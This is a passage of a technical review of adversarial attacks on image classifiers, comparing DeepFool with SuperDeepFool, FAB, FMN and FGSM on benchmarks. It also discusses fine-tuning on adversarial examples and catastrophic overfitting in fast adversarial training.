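| Robust MNIST network | 5.31 | 1.37 | 3.34 | 1.34 | 3.9 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.7 |

DeepFool's median perturbation is 1.7 to 3.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's, and FAB and FMN also found much shorter perturbations than DeepFool did. DeepFool used 14 to 43 gradients per image on these networks, SuperDeepFool used 25 to 52, and FAB and FMN used between 100 and 10,000. The ranking among the stronger attacks is less certain, because a difference between 0.09 and 0.10 could be mostly rounding. On the MNIST network, the ALMA attack achieved a smaller median than SuperDeepFool, 1.26, but used 1,000 gradients.

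Some of the figures are inconsistent. DeepFool's perturbation size on an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 is 0.26 in this comparison but 0.19 in another experiment in the same paper. Using 0.19 would lower the ratio for that network from 2.9 to 1.9. The paper's two versions also give different results for the Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) attack on the MNIST network. For a 1,000-iteration run that fooled 99.27% of the images, the median perturbation size is 1.97 in the preprint and 1.46 in the later version. The preprint gives 1.46 for a 100-iteration run that fooled only 94.34%.

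The second experiment on WRN-28-10 helps separate the two sources of error, excess length and imperfect direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened each finished perturbation with a line search, which looks for the point along the same direction where the label changes. This removes the excess length but can't correct the direction.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
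| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Robust network 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Robust network 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Robust network 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%. This closed about 70% of the gap to SuperDeepFool on the third robust network but only about 30% on the ordinary network, where most of the error came from the perturbation's direction. A line search therefore improves DeepFool's margin estimates and takes little computation, but how much error remains depends on the network.

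The error also varies enough to distort comparisons between networks. The same researchers trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median perturbation more than doubled, from 0.40 without pooling to 0.90 with it, while SuperDeepFool's rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. The network with pooling is more robust by both measures, but most of the improvement measured with DeepFool is due to DeepFool's error.

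The developers also tested SuperDeepFool as a replacement for the targeted version of PGD in AutoAttack, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. They allowed at most ten iterations and rescaled any perturbation that exceeded the radius. On six robust CIFAR-10 networks, the modified ensemble needed 23% to 65% fewer gradients than the original. The measured robust accuracy ranged from 4.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the modified ensemble was usually at least as strong but missed some adversarial examples that the original found.

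### How FAB and FMN keep searching

FAB builds on DeepFool's geometry and ranks rival classes by the same ratios in each norm. But it runs for a set number of iterations, uses projections that keep the search close to the decision boundary, and finishes with its own line search, so a single step far past the boundary doesn't determine the result. The additional line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% or more but made no difference to FAB's on the same four networks.

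FMN relies less on an estimate of the distance. It extends DDN, an $\ell_2$ attack, to other norms, including $\ell_\infty$. Like PGD, FMN follows the gradient inside a ball around the image, but it changes the ball's radius as it runs. Scionis and colleagues, who reuse this rule in their own attack, explain that the radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far when the current point fools the network, and grows when it doesn't. The adjustments become smaller over time, so the search settles near the boundary.

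Suppose FMN searches within a radius of 8 pixel levels and finds an adversarial perturbation of size 7. It then shrinks the radius and searches again. If it finds no adversarial example, it increases the radius. FMN can change direction throughout this process, whereas a line search after DeepFool keeps the direction fixed.

FMN requires the user to choose a number of iterations, and choosing too few can lower its success rate. On the robust MNIST network, it fooled 89% of the images with 1,000 iterations but only 67.8% with 100. DeepFool stops when it succeeds, so the user doesn't have to set a minimum number of iterations. It fooled 93.4% of the images on this network.

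### The gap in the infinity norm

The tests of length and angle above all concern $\ell_2$ DeepFool, but two sets of measurements cover the $\ell_\infty$ variant. The first comes from an $\ell_\infty$ version of SuperDeepFool, which the preprint left to future work and the 2024 paper tests briefly. It replaces the projection in step 3 with a sign step from the original image:

$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

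On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report these median $\ell_\infty$ sizes, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Attack | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| FAB | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| FMN | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| $\ell_\infty$ SuperDeepFool | 0.019 | 0.027 |

DeepFool's median perturbation is about 1.6 times that of the new attack, a smaller ratio than on most of the networks in the $\ell_2$ comparison. DeepFool also failed to fool about 3% of the images. The gap to FMN is 23% to 29%.

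These sizes are hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's results. The paper cites Mądry and colleagues for the first network. AutoAttack at 8/255, or 0.031, fools their published network on roughly half of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. If this is the same network, a median of 0.019 would make SuperDeepFool much stronger than AutoAttack. The second network seems to be one that the paper also tests with AutoAttack elsewhere. In that test, AutoAttack fools the network on about half of the correctly classified images at 6/255, or 0.024, so it is stronger than SuperDeepFool, and DeepFool's median of 0.043 is about 80% too long.

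*AttackBench* provides a broader test by a team that didn't develop DeepFool. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image they took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found as the best available estimate of the minimum. They then gave each attack an optimality score, which is equivalent to

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0,\ \varepsilon_0 - d_i)}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*)}.$$

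The sums run over the correctly classified images. For each image, $d_i$ is the distance the attack found and $d_i^*$ is the smallest known distance, while $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest $d_i^*$. An attack that matches the smallest known distance on every image scores 100%.

The score doesn't directly measure how much longer an attack's perturbations are than the smallest known ones. Suppose the smallest known distances for three images are 2, 4 and 10, and an attack returns 3, 6 and 15, each 50% too long. Its score is $(7 + 4 + 0)/(8 + 6 + 0)$, or 79%. If the smallest known distances were 8, 9 and 10 instead, an attack with the same relative error would score 0%.

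The table shows $\ell_\infty$ scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark, with Foolbox's version of DeepFool.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool | FGSM | FAB | FMN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 67.0% | 56.2% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Certified defence | 79.5% | 84.1% | 96.6% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27.0% | 62.1% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9% | 51.8% | 0.6% | 81.1% |
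| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 59.7% | 60.3% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Average | 46.8% | 62.9% | 78.3% | 90.4% |

FGSM did better here than in the 2015 comparison because the benchmark chose a separate step length for each image. It started at 1/255, doubled or halved $\varepsilon$ until it had bracketed the smallest successful value, and then narrowed the interval, with ten trials in total. In this fairer comparison, FGSM beats DeepFool on four of the five networks, although one result is almost a tie, and DeepFool wins on the undefended network.

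One likely reason is that the search over $\varepsilon$ removes excess length, while DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. The benchmark used each library's default settings and didn't test DeepFool with a line search, so it doesn't show which attack would find smaller perturbations if both had one.

The network that obscures gradients greatly lowers DeepFool's average. DeepFool and FAB both estimate the distance to the boundary from the size of the gradient, and both score below 1% on that network. FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient's components and finds the step length by trial and error. Without that network, DeepFool averages 58.3% and FGSM 65.7%, so FGSM still averages higher.

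### DeepFool in attack benchmarks

In the $\ell_2$ norm, Foolbox's DeepFool averaged 40.6% on the same five networks, compared with 92.9% for DDN. Cinà and colleagues list DeepFool among the five worst attacks in both norms, but it was much faster than the strongest attacks. On the undefended network, DeepFool's original $\ell_2$ code made 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, while DDN made almost 1,000 of each.

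DeepFool's results also depend on the implementation. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox averaged only 32.3%. On the undefended network, it used the entire budget of 2,000 passes on average and fooled 78.1% of the images, whereas Foolbox's version fooled all of them with 161 passes. The toolbox's tiny default overshoot may be the cause.

*Adversarial Frontiers*, the July 2026 paper by Scionis and colleagues, leaves DeepFool out of its pool of attacks. The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and ALMA, but not FAB or SuperDeepFool. The paper therefore doesn't show how DeepFool compares with current attacks, though DeepFool's absence suggests that the researchers didn't expect it to compete with them.

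They built ensembles from the pool with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the result most per additional pass. They chose the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the ensemble with 4,000 passes per image used 800 for FMN and the rest for a minimum-norm version of PGD. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the algorithm didn't select FMN or DDN. The $\ell_2$ ensemble with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 test networks.

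Some attacks in the larger ensembles target a chosen wrong class. They try up to nine wrong classes in order of the network's confidence, whereas DeepFool would order them by estimated distance. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the order matters only if the budget runs out. On ImageNet, the attacks leave out 990 wrong classes, possibly including the one with the nearest boundary.

The minimum-norm version of PGD in this work still uses DeepFool's distance formula to set its first radius. The formula gives a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient. The attack then corrects this estimate with FMN's rule for the radius.

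## Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples: the original experiments

In the 2015 DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples make good training data. They fine-tuned four trained networks for a few more epochs on examples from either DeepFool or FGSM. The DeepFool examples made the networks more robust, while the FGSM examples made them less accurate and sometimes less robust, which the researchers attributed to the size of FGSM's perturbations.

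### The loss just past the boundary and far beyond it

Training keeps the original label, so an adversarial example's effect on the network depends on how far past the boundary it lies. With two classes, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{f'})$, where $f'$ is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's.

A handwritten 1 might have an $f'$ of −2, with 7 as the other class. If $f'$ rises by 0.5 for each pixel level the image moves in DeepFool's direction, the boundary is 4 levels away.

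| Training image | Levels moved | $f'$ | Loss | Probability of "7" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| DeepFool with 2% overshoot | 4.08 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Twice that perturbation | 8.16 | 2.08 | 2.20 | 0.89 |
| Three times that perturbation | 12.24 | 4.12 | 4.14 | 0.98 |

With two classes, DeepFool's example has a loss just above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the value on the decision boundary. The loss on the boundary is somewhat higher when there are more classes, because the remaining classes also have some probability.

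The last column is also the derivative of the loss with respect to $f'$, so it measures how strongly a weight update pushes $f'$ down at that image. This push is about four times as strong for DeepFool's example as for the original image. Tripling the perturbation makes the loss almost six times as large but the push slightly less than twice as strong.

The position of the example therefore matters more than the size of its loss. Training on DeepFool's example pushes the boundary outwards near the original image. It keeps doing so after the network gets the label right, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. If training lowers $f'$ at this example to −1 and the slope stays the same, the boundary moves from 4 to 6.08 levels. The margin grows by 52%, although the example was only 2% past the old boundary.

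The tripled perturbation pushes the image into a region that may belong to the other class. If a real 7 lies 10 levels away from a 1 in the same direction, the network has to learn that an image beyond that 7 is a 1.

### Five extra epochs

The 2015 experiments used the two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks from the size comparison with FGSM. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues perturbed the training images with one of the attacks and trained on the perturbed images alone for five epochs, at half the previous learning rate. As a control, they trained each network for five more epochs on the original images. They measured robustness as before, by the average relative $\ell_2$ size of DeepFool's perturbations on the test set.

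Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised this measure by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network (NIN), and a single epoch was enough for a clear improvement. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples could lower it. The two attacks also had opposite effects on the error rate for unperturbed test images:

| Network | Clean images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
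| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning on FGSM examples increases test error by 3 to 10 percentage points. Most of the improvements under DeepFool are small enough to be due to chance. The 0.3-point improvement on NIN corresponds to 30 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

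LeNet on CIFAR-10 improved by 2.6 points, but the reason isn't certain. The errors in the "clean images" column are identical to those the paper gives for the networks before fine-tuning. If the column repeats those figures, the table doesn't separate the effect of DeepFool's examples from that of five more epochs at a lower learning rate.

### The over-perturbation hypothesis

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that FGSM's examples do harm because they are perturbed too much. Such images are unlikely to occur in the test data, and on MNIST the perturbation can turn one digit into another while the label stays the same. They compare training on them to augmenting a training set with geometric transformations, which becomes counterproductive when the transformations are too large.

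The DeepFool paper tests whether perturbation length affects robustness by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 and 3 and fine-tuning a network on each version. Larger factors gave lower robustness. This is good evidence that length matters, because the directions stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't show whether a factor of 1.1 would be better or worse than 1, or how FGSM's directions would perform with shorter steps.

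Rozsa, Rudd and Boult provide some of the missing comparisons for LeNet on MNIST in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016). They searched along each attack's direction for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, so the length of FGSM perturbations also varied by image. They did the same with their own "hot/cold" attack, which raises the score of a chosen wrong class and lowers that of the original class.

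| Examples used for fine-tuning | Error on MNIST test images | Error on adversarial images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| FGSM, shortest successful step | 0.79% | 31.1% |
| Hot/cold, shortest successful step | 0.68% | 21.1% |
| Hot/cold, 5% longer | 0.67% | 14.9% |

With fitted lengths, FGSM examples lowered the error, whereas in 2015 they had raised it from 1% to 4.4%. This fits the over-perturbation hypothesis. However, the shortest perturbations were not the best ones for training. Lengthening them by 5% cut the error on adversarial images by almost a third and left the clean error about the same. (The adversarial test set included some lengthened examples, which may have favoured this version.)

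Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, also found that going slightly past the boundary helped. They counted an example as adversarial only if the wrong class led by a set logit gap, partly because rounding to whole pixel levels would otherwise cancel many perturbations. They report that, for one of their two attacks, a smaller gap improved robustness less.

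These results are compatible with the 2015 test, because factors of 2 and 3 are far from 1.05 and DeepFool's examples often lie well past the boundary. Many still fool the network after their perturbations are shortened by almost a tenth. Together, the results suggest that the best training examples lie a little beyond the boundary, though nobody in these studies found the best distance.

### Goodfellow's opposite result

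Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples and found that the error on clean MNIST images fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues respond in a footnote that the setups differ significantly, because the earlier experiment used a modified cost function and theirs was straightforward fine-tuning. The modified function is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\left(x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x, y),\ y\right).$$

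Half of the loss therefore came from clean images. The attack also generated new examples throughout training, so they always matched the current network.

The drop from 0.94% to 0.84% amounts to ten test images, but the evidence from a larger network was stronger. Adversarial training lowered that network's clean error from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs, and its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

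Perturbation size alone doesn't explain why the two groups disagree. Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and noted that people can easily read digits altered this much. The DeepFool paper doesn't clearly state which $\varepsilon$ it used for fine-tuning. For its measurements, it used the value that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified, which on the MNIST LeNet made the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm as large as the image's.

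If fine-tuning used the same values, they were about 0.26 for that network and 0.11 for the fully connected one in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as a fraction of the brightest pixel value. The fully connected network's error rose from 1.7% to 4.9%, even though 0.11 is less than half of Goodfellow's $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the values would be roughly 6 or 7 pixel levels, which is below the usual radius of 8 and too small to change what a photograph shows.

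The lack of clean images is a more likely cause. The 2015 experiments included none when fine-tuning on adversarial examples, but this probably mattered much less for DeepFool than for FGSM. On NIN, DeepFool's perturbations were only 2.3% as long as the images, so the network was still training on nearly clean photographs. FGSM's perturbations were five times as long as DeepFool's.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network on the 50,000 original images plus 50,000 FGSM examples with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.07, more than twice 8/255. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 92.37% to 92.45%. So large FGSM perturbations don't have to reduce clean accuracy if the original images stay in the training set, and the 2015 comparison doesn't show that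 FGSM examples are bad training data in general.

### Measuring robustness with the training attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that the choice of attack can distort the measurement of robustness. They fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples again, with the learning rate cut by 90%, and measured its robustness with both attacks after each epoch. FGSM overestimated the gain and did not reveal a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

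The same concern applies to their main result, since they used DeepFool both to create the training examples and to measure the improvement. Bastani and colleagues criticise this practice, which was common at the time, and show how it can mislead. They measured the share of MNIST test digits with an adversarial example within 20 pixel levels, using an older optimisation attack and their own method based on linear programming. They then fine-tuned LeNet for two rounds on each method's examples.

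| Network | Share found by the older attack | Share found by linear programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on the older attack's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on the older attack's examples reduced the number of vulnerable digits by a quarter when measured with that same attack, but by less than 3% when measured with the stronger method. The network had mostly learned to resist the attack it was trained on. On NIN, even the linear-programming examples lowered the share of vulnerable images only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

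The problem still occurs. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that, after one detector had trained on FGSM examples, FGSM fooled it only 0.05% of the time, while PGD fooled it 53.8% of the time.

The 2015 paper also reports only average distances, not robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, so the small margins may not have grown at all. DeepFool overestimates the margin by different amounts on different networks, so part of the measured gain could be a change in that overestimate.

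### Repeating the experiment with other attacks

Part of the result does hold under other attacks. In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) repeated the fine-tuning with a fixed set of DeepFool examples, as a baseline for their own method. They tested the networks with DeepFool, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), a slower minimum-norm attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image. The table compares each network before and after fine-tuning, and the distances are average $\ell_2$ perturbation sizes.

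| Network | Clean accuracy | Change in DeepFool distance | Change in C&W distance | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.31% → 98.49% | +44% | +39% | 1.2% → 4.1% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.02% → 99.18% | +28% | +22% | 26.2% → 50.7% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 79.74% → 80.65% | +17% | +7% | 21.3% → 27.1% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 89.64% → 89.87% | +23% | +17% | 34.4% → 45.5% |

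All four networks became more robust to attacks not used in their training, and none lost clean accuracy. The measured improvement was larger with DeepFool than with C&W, but the difference was small except on the small convolutional network. The gains were smaller than the 50% and 40% reported in 2015, though only slightly on the fully connected network. This is puzzling, because Yan and colleagues describe their results as slightly better than the originals.

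The PGD figures also show that the resulting robustness was modest. The attack's $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 budget was about a third of 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD kept 45.8% accuracy at 8/255, about the same as NIN at the smaller budget, although it was a different network.

### What stored examples can teach

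The gains may have been modest partly because the 2015 experiments used the same perturbed images for all five epochs. Once the decision boundary has moved past those images, they no longer show where the network is vulnerable.

In the example of the handwritten 1, training moved the boundary from 4 to 6.08 levels. The network now classifies the stored image at 4.08 levels correctly, with a loss of 0.31. A new DeepFool example would lie at about 6.2 levels and have a loss of about 0.72. Min-max adversarial training generates such new examples for every batch, so the 2015 experiments tested a much weaker method than what is usually called adversarial training today.

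Thakur and colleagues examined this difference directly on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They added one stored DeepFool example for each original training image and retrained the networks. They then tested the retrained networks on DeepFool images made for the old networks, and also ran new attacks against the retrained networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on stored DeepFool images | Images fooled by a new DeepFool attack |
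| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.02% | 90.13% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 72.42% | 71% | 99% |

They conclude that retraining fails as a defence against DeepFool. Retraining on FGSM examples, by contrast, reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images on which FGSM fooled the classifier from 92.82% to about 45%.

The comparison is misleading, though. DeepFool keeps perturbing an image until its label changes, so it would probably still fool 99% of the images even if every margin had doubled, whereas FGSM's fixed step can fool fewer images as margins grow. Comparing the sizes of DeepFool's perturbations before and after retraining would show whether retraining helped against it, but Thakur and colleagues don't report them. The high accuracy on stored images isn't strong evidence of robustness either, because those images lay just past the old boundary and a slight shift of the boundary was enough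 to correct many of them.

More recent work tends to test with DeepFool and train with another attack. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) train on PGD examples and report 83.0% accuracy under DeepFool, compared with 47% for an earlier method. They also add slight random noise to the test images, which can easily push an image barely past the boundary back into its original class, so the 83.0% is a poor measure of the size of the margins.

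The 2015 DeepFool paper fine-tuned networks only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet experiments only measured robustness. Yan and colleagues didn't run their DeepFool baseline on ImageNet either. Later papers sometimes claim more than the 2015 experiments showed. For example, *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (2021) says the DeepFool paper concluded that training on its examples is an effective way to build robust networks on large-scale datasets.

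## Training on one-step l-infinity DeepFool and on FGSM

The 2015 experiments fine-tuned already trained networks on stored examples. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli instead trained networks from scratch, generating new one-step DeepFool examples (DF∞-1) for every batch, and compared the result with FGSM training. At the usual radius of 8/255, both methods led to catastrophic overfitting. The collapse came later and took longer with DeepFool, but robust accuracy still fell to zero.

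### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on a weak attack suddenly loses robustness to strong ones, while its accuracy under the weak attack rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, describe a typical case, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

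The collapse affects training images as well as test images, so the network has overfitted to the weak attack rather than to the training images. Robust overfitting is a separate problem, in which robust accuracy on test images slowly declines during long adversarial training, even with PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named catastrophic overfitting and proposed a simple remedy. Their version of FGSM starts from a random point in the $\varepsilon$-ball, takes one sign step of length $\alpha$, and clips the result back into the ball.

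They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with PGD-50-10, which runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random-start FGSM, $\alpha$ = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random-start FGSM, $\alpha$ = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
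| Random-start FGSM, $\alpha$ = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start prevented the collapse, but doubling the step length made it happen again. Early stopping, which ends training when PGD accuracy on a batch of training images drops, preserved some robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. Training with random-start FGSM took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD-7 with the same speed-ups.

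Andriushchenko and Flammarion later found that the random start raised the largest workable radius only from 6/255 to 9/255; at 10/255, robust accuracy was again 0%. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), random-start FGSM still collapses when training runs for many epochs, and it succeeds in short runs because the network can retain its robustness when catastrophic overfitting occurs.

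### Results for DF∞-1

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, in batches of 256 images. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

At 8/255, FGSM training collapsed around epoch 13. With DF∞-1, accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall between epochs 36 and 38 and reached zero around epoch 65. The decline took almost 30 epochs, compared with one or two for FGSM.

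They also varied the radius to see where each method breaks down:

| Training attack | Radii without collapse | Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | up to 5/255 | above 5/255 |
| DF∞-1 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| Random-start FGSM, $\alpha = \varepsilon$ | up to 8/255 | above 8/255 |
| Random-start DF∞-1 | up to 16/255 | none reported |

Without a random start, fitting the step length to each image helped only a little, since training with DF∞-1 worked up to 6/255 and training with FGSM up to 5/255. It helped much more with a random start, but Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the resulting robust accuracy as suboptimal. They show this accuracy only as a curve, and their table of averages over five training runs omits both DeepFool versions.

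These results come from a master's thesis, and the DeepFool runs cover one architecture and one dataset. The comparison of radii for plain DF∞-1 is valid only if the code clipped the perturbations to the $\varepsilon$-ball, a step the published formula doesn't include. Without clipping, training at 6/255 and at 8/255 would have been identical, so the different outcomes could only be due to chance.

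### Two different collapses

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined how the decision boundary changes during the collapse. For a given image, they plotted the predicted class over a plane through two perturbations, one from $\ell_2$ DeepFool and one from the training attack. They also scaled the training attack's perturbations to different lengths and measured accuracy on the whole test set.

Before the FGSM-trained network collapsed, longer steps fooled more images. Afterwards, a step about 20% of the full length fooled the most. A new decision boundary had appeared along the attack direction, and the full step overshot the misclassified region. FGSM training uses only the full step, so it no longer exposed the weakness.

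To see the order of events, they resumed training from epoch 12 and tested the network as it passed through the next 784 batches, or four epochs:

- Up to batch 140, the network was still robust, and longer FGSM steps were more effective.
- Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero. The $\ell_2$ DeepFool perturbations became shorter and needed more iterations. Accuracy rose to about the same level under 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step, so the FGSM direction had stopped working at all three lengths.
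- After batch 392, the gradient with respect to the image grew quickly, and the 20% step began to fool images again.

This suggests that the new boundary along the FGSM direction became widespread only after the network had lost its robustness. The boundary can help explain why the network doesn't recover, but it is less convincing as the original cause of the loss.

The DF∞-1 network collapsed differently. The attack's steps became shorter on average, until they were too short to fool the network, even though PGD could still find adversarial examples for every test image. Longer steps remained more effective than shorter ones throughout, along both the FGSM and the DeepFool directions, and no new boundary appeared.

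One summary sentence in the thesis gives the FGSM result backwards, saying that small perturbations become less effective than large ones after the collapse. The plots and the surrounding text show the opposite, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

### Why DeepFool's steps get shorter

The steps may shrink because the gradient grows. Before the overshoot, the $\ell_\infty$ step has length $|f'| / \|w'\|_1$, so if the gradient becomes five times as large and the logit difference stays the same, the step becomes one fifth as long. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured both shorter steps and larger gradients after the collapse, but they didn't derive one from the other, so this explanation is an inference.

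A steep gradient alone doesn't make the attack fail. If the logits are affine, a steeper gradient also moves the boundary closer, so the shorter step still reaches it. The step falls short only if the logit difference rises quickly near the image and more slowly further away.

Suppose there are two classes and $f'$ starts at −2. Before the collapse, $f'$ rises by 0.4 for each pixel level along the sign direction. After the collapse, it rises at a rate of 2 per level for the first half level and then 0.25 per level.

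| | Estimated distance | Actual distance | Step with overshoot | $f'$ after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 5 levels | 5 levels | 5.1 levels | 0.04 |
| After | 1 level | 4.5 levels | 1.02 levels | −0.87 |

The boundary has hardly moved, but DF∞-1 now takes a step one fifth as long and leaves the label unchanged. An FGSM step of 8 levels would still change the label. If this happens to many images, DF∞-1 trains the network on nearly clean images, and the training loss does nothing to keep the gradient near those images from getting even steeper. FGSM's steps can't shrink because their length is fixed.

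The other measurements fit this explanation. $\ell_2$ DeepFool also needed more iterations after the DF∞-1 collapse, which suggests that the linear approximation had become less accurate. However, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured the $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient, whereas the formula uses the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient of a logit difference, so the evidence is indirect.

After the collapse, the input gradients of the FGSM-trained network were almost ten times as large as those of the DF∞-1 network. The average distance to the boundary, measured with $\ell_2$ DeepFool, dropped in both networks but remained larger in the DF∞-1 network. DeepFool's measurement error could account for part of that difference. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the shrinking steps may also have slowed the DF∞-1 collapse.

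### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the FGSM collapse to the network losing local linearity. FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ball if the loss gradient is constant there. To measure how far the gradient is from constant, they compute the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball, averaged over images. This gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse around epoch 23.

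A very small network, with a single convolutional layer and four filters, also collapsed when trained. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta} \left[ 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x L(x, y),\ \nabla_x L(x + \eta, y) \right) \right]$$

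Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation in the $\varepsilon$-ball, not DeepFool's overshoot, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse even at $\varepsilon = 32/255$, but it took about three times as long, because computing the weight update requires differentiating through the gradients.

GradAlign might not be enough for DF∞-1. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, whereas DF∞-1 also uses its size. In the two-class example above, the gradient weakens half a level away from the image but doesn't change direction. The cosine is therefore 1 and the penalty is zero, yet the DeepFool step covers less than a quarter of the distance to the boundary. None of these studies combines the two methods, so this is a prediction.

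Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start works because the training examples then fill the whole ball instead of lying at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who offer a different explanation, tested this by training a network with ten-step PGD and pushing every perturbation to a corner. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, about the same as the 50.48% from ordinary ten-step PGD training.

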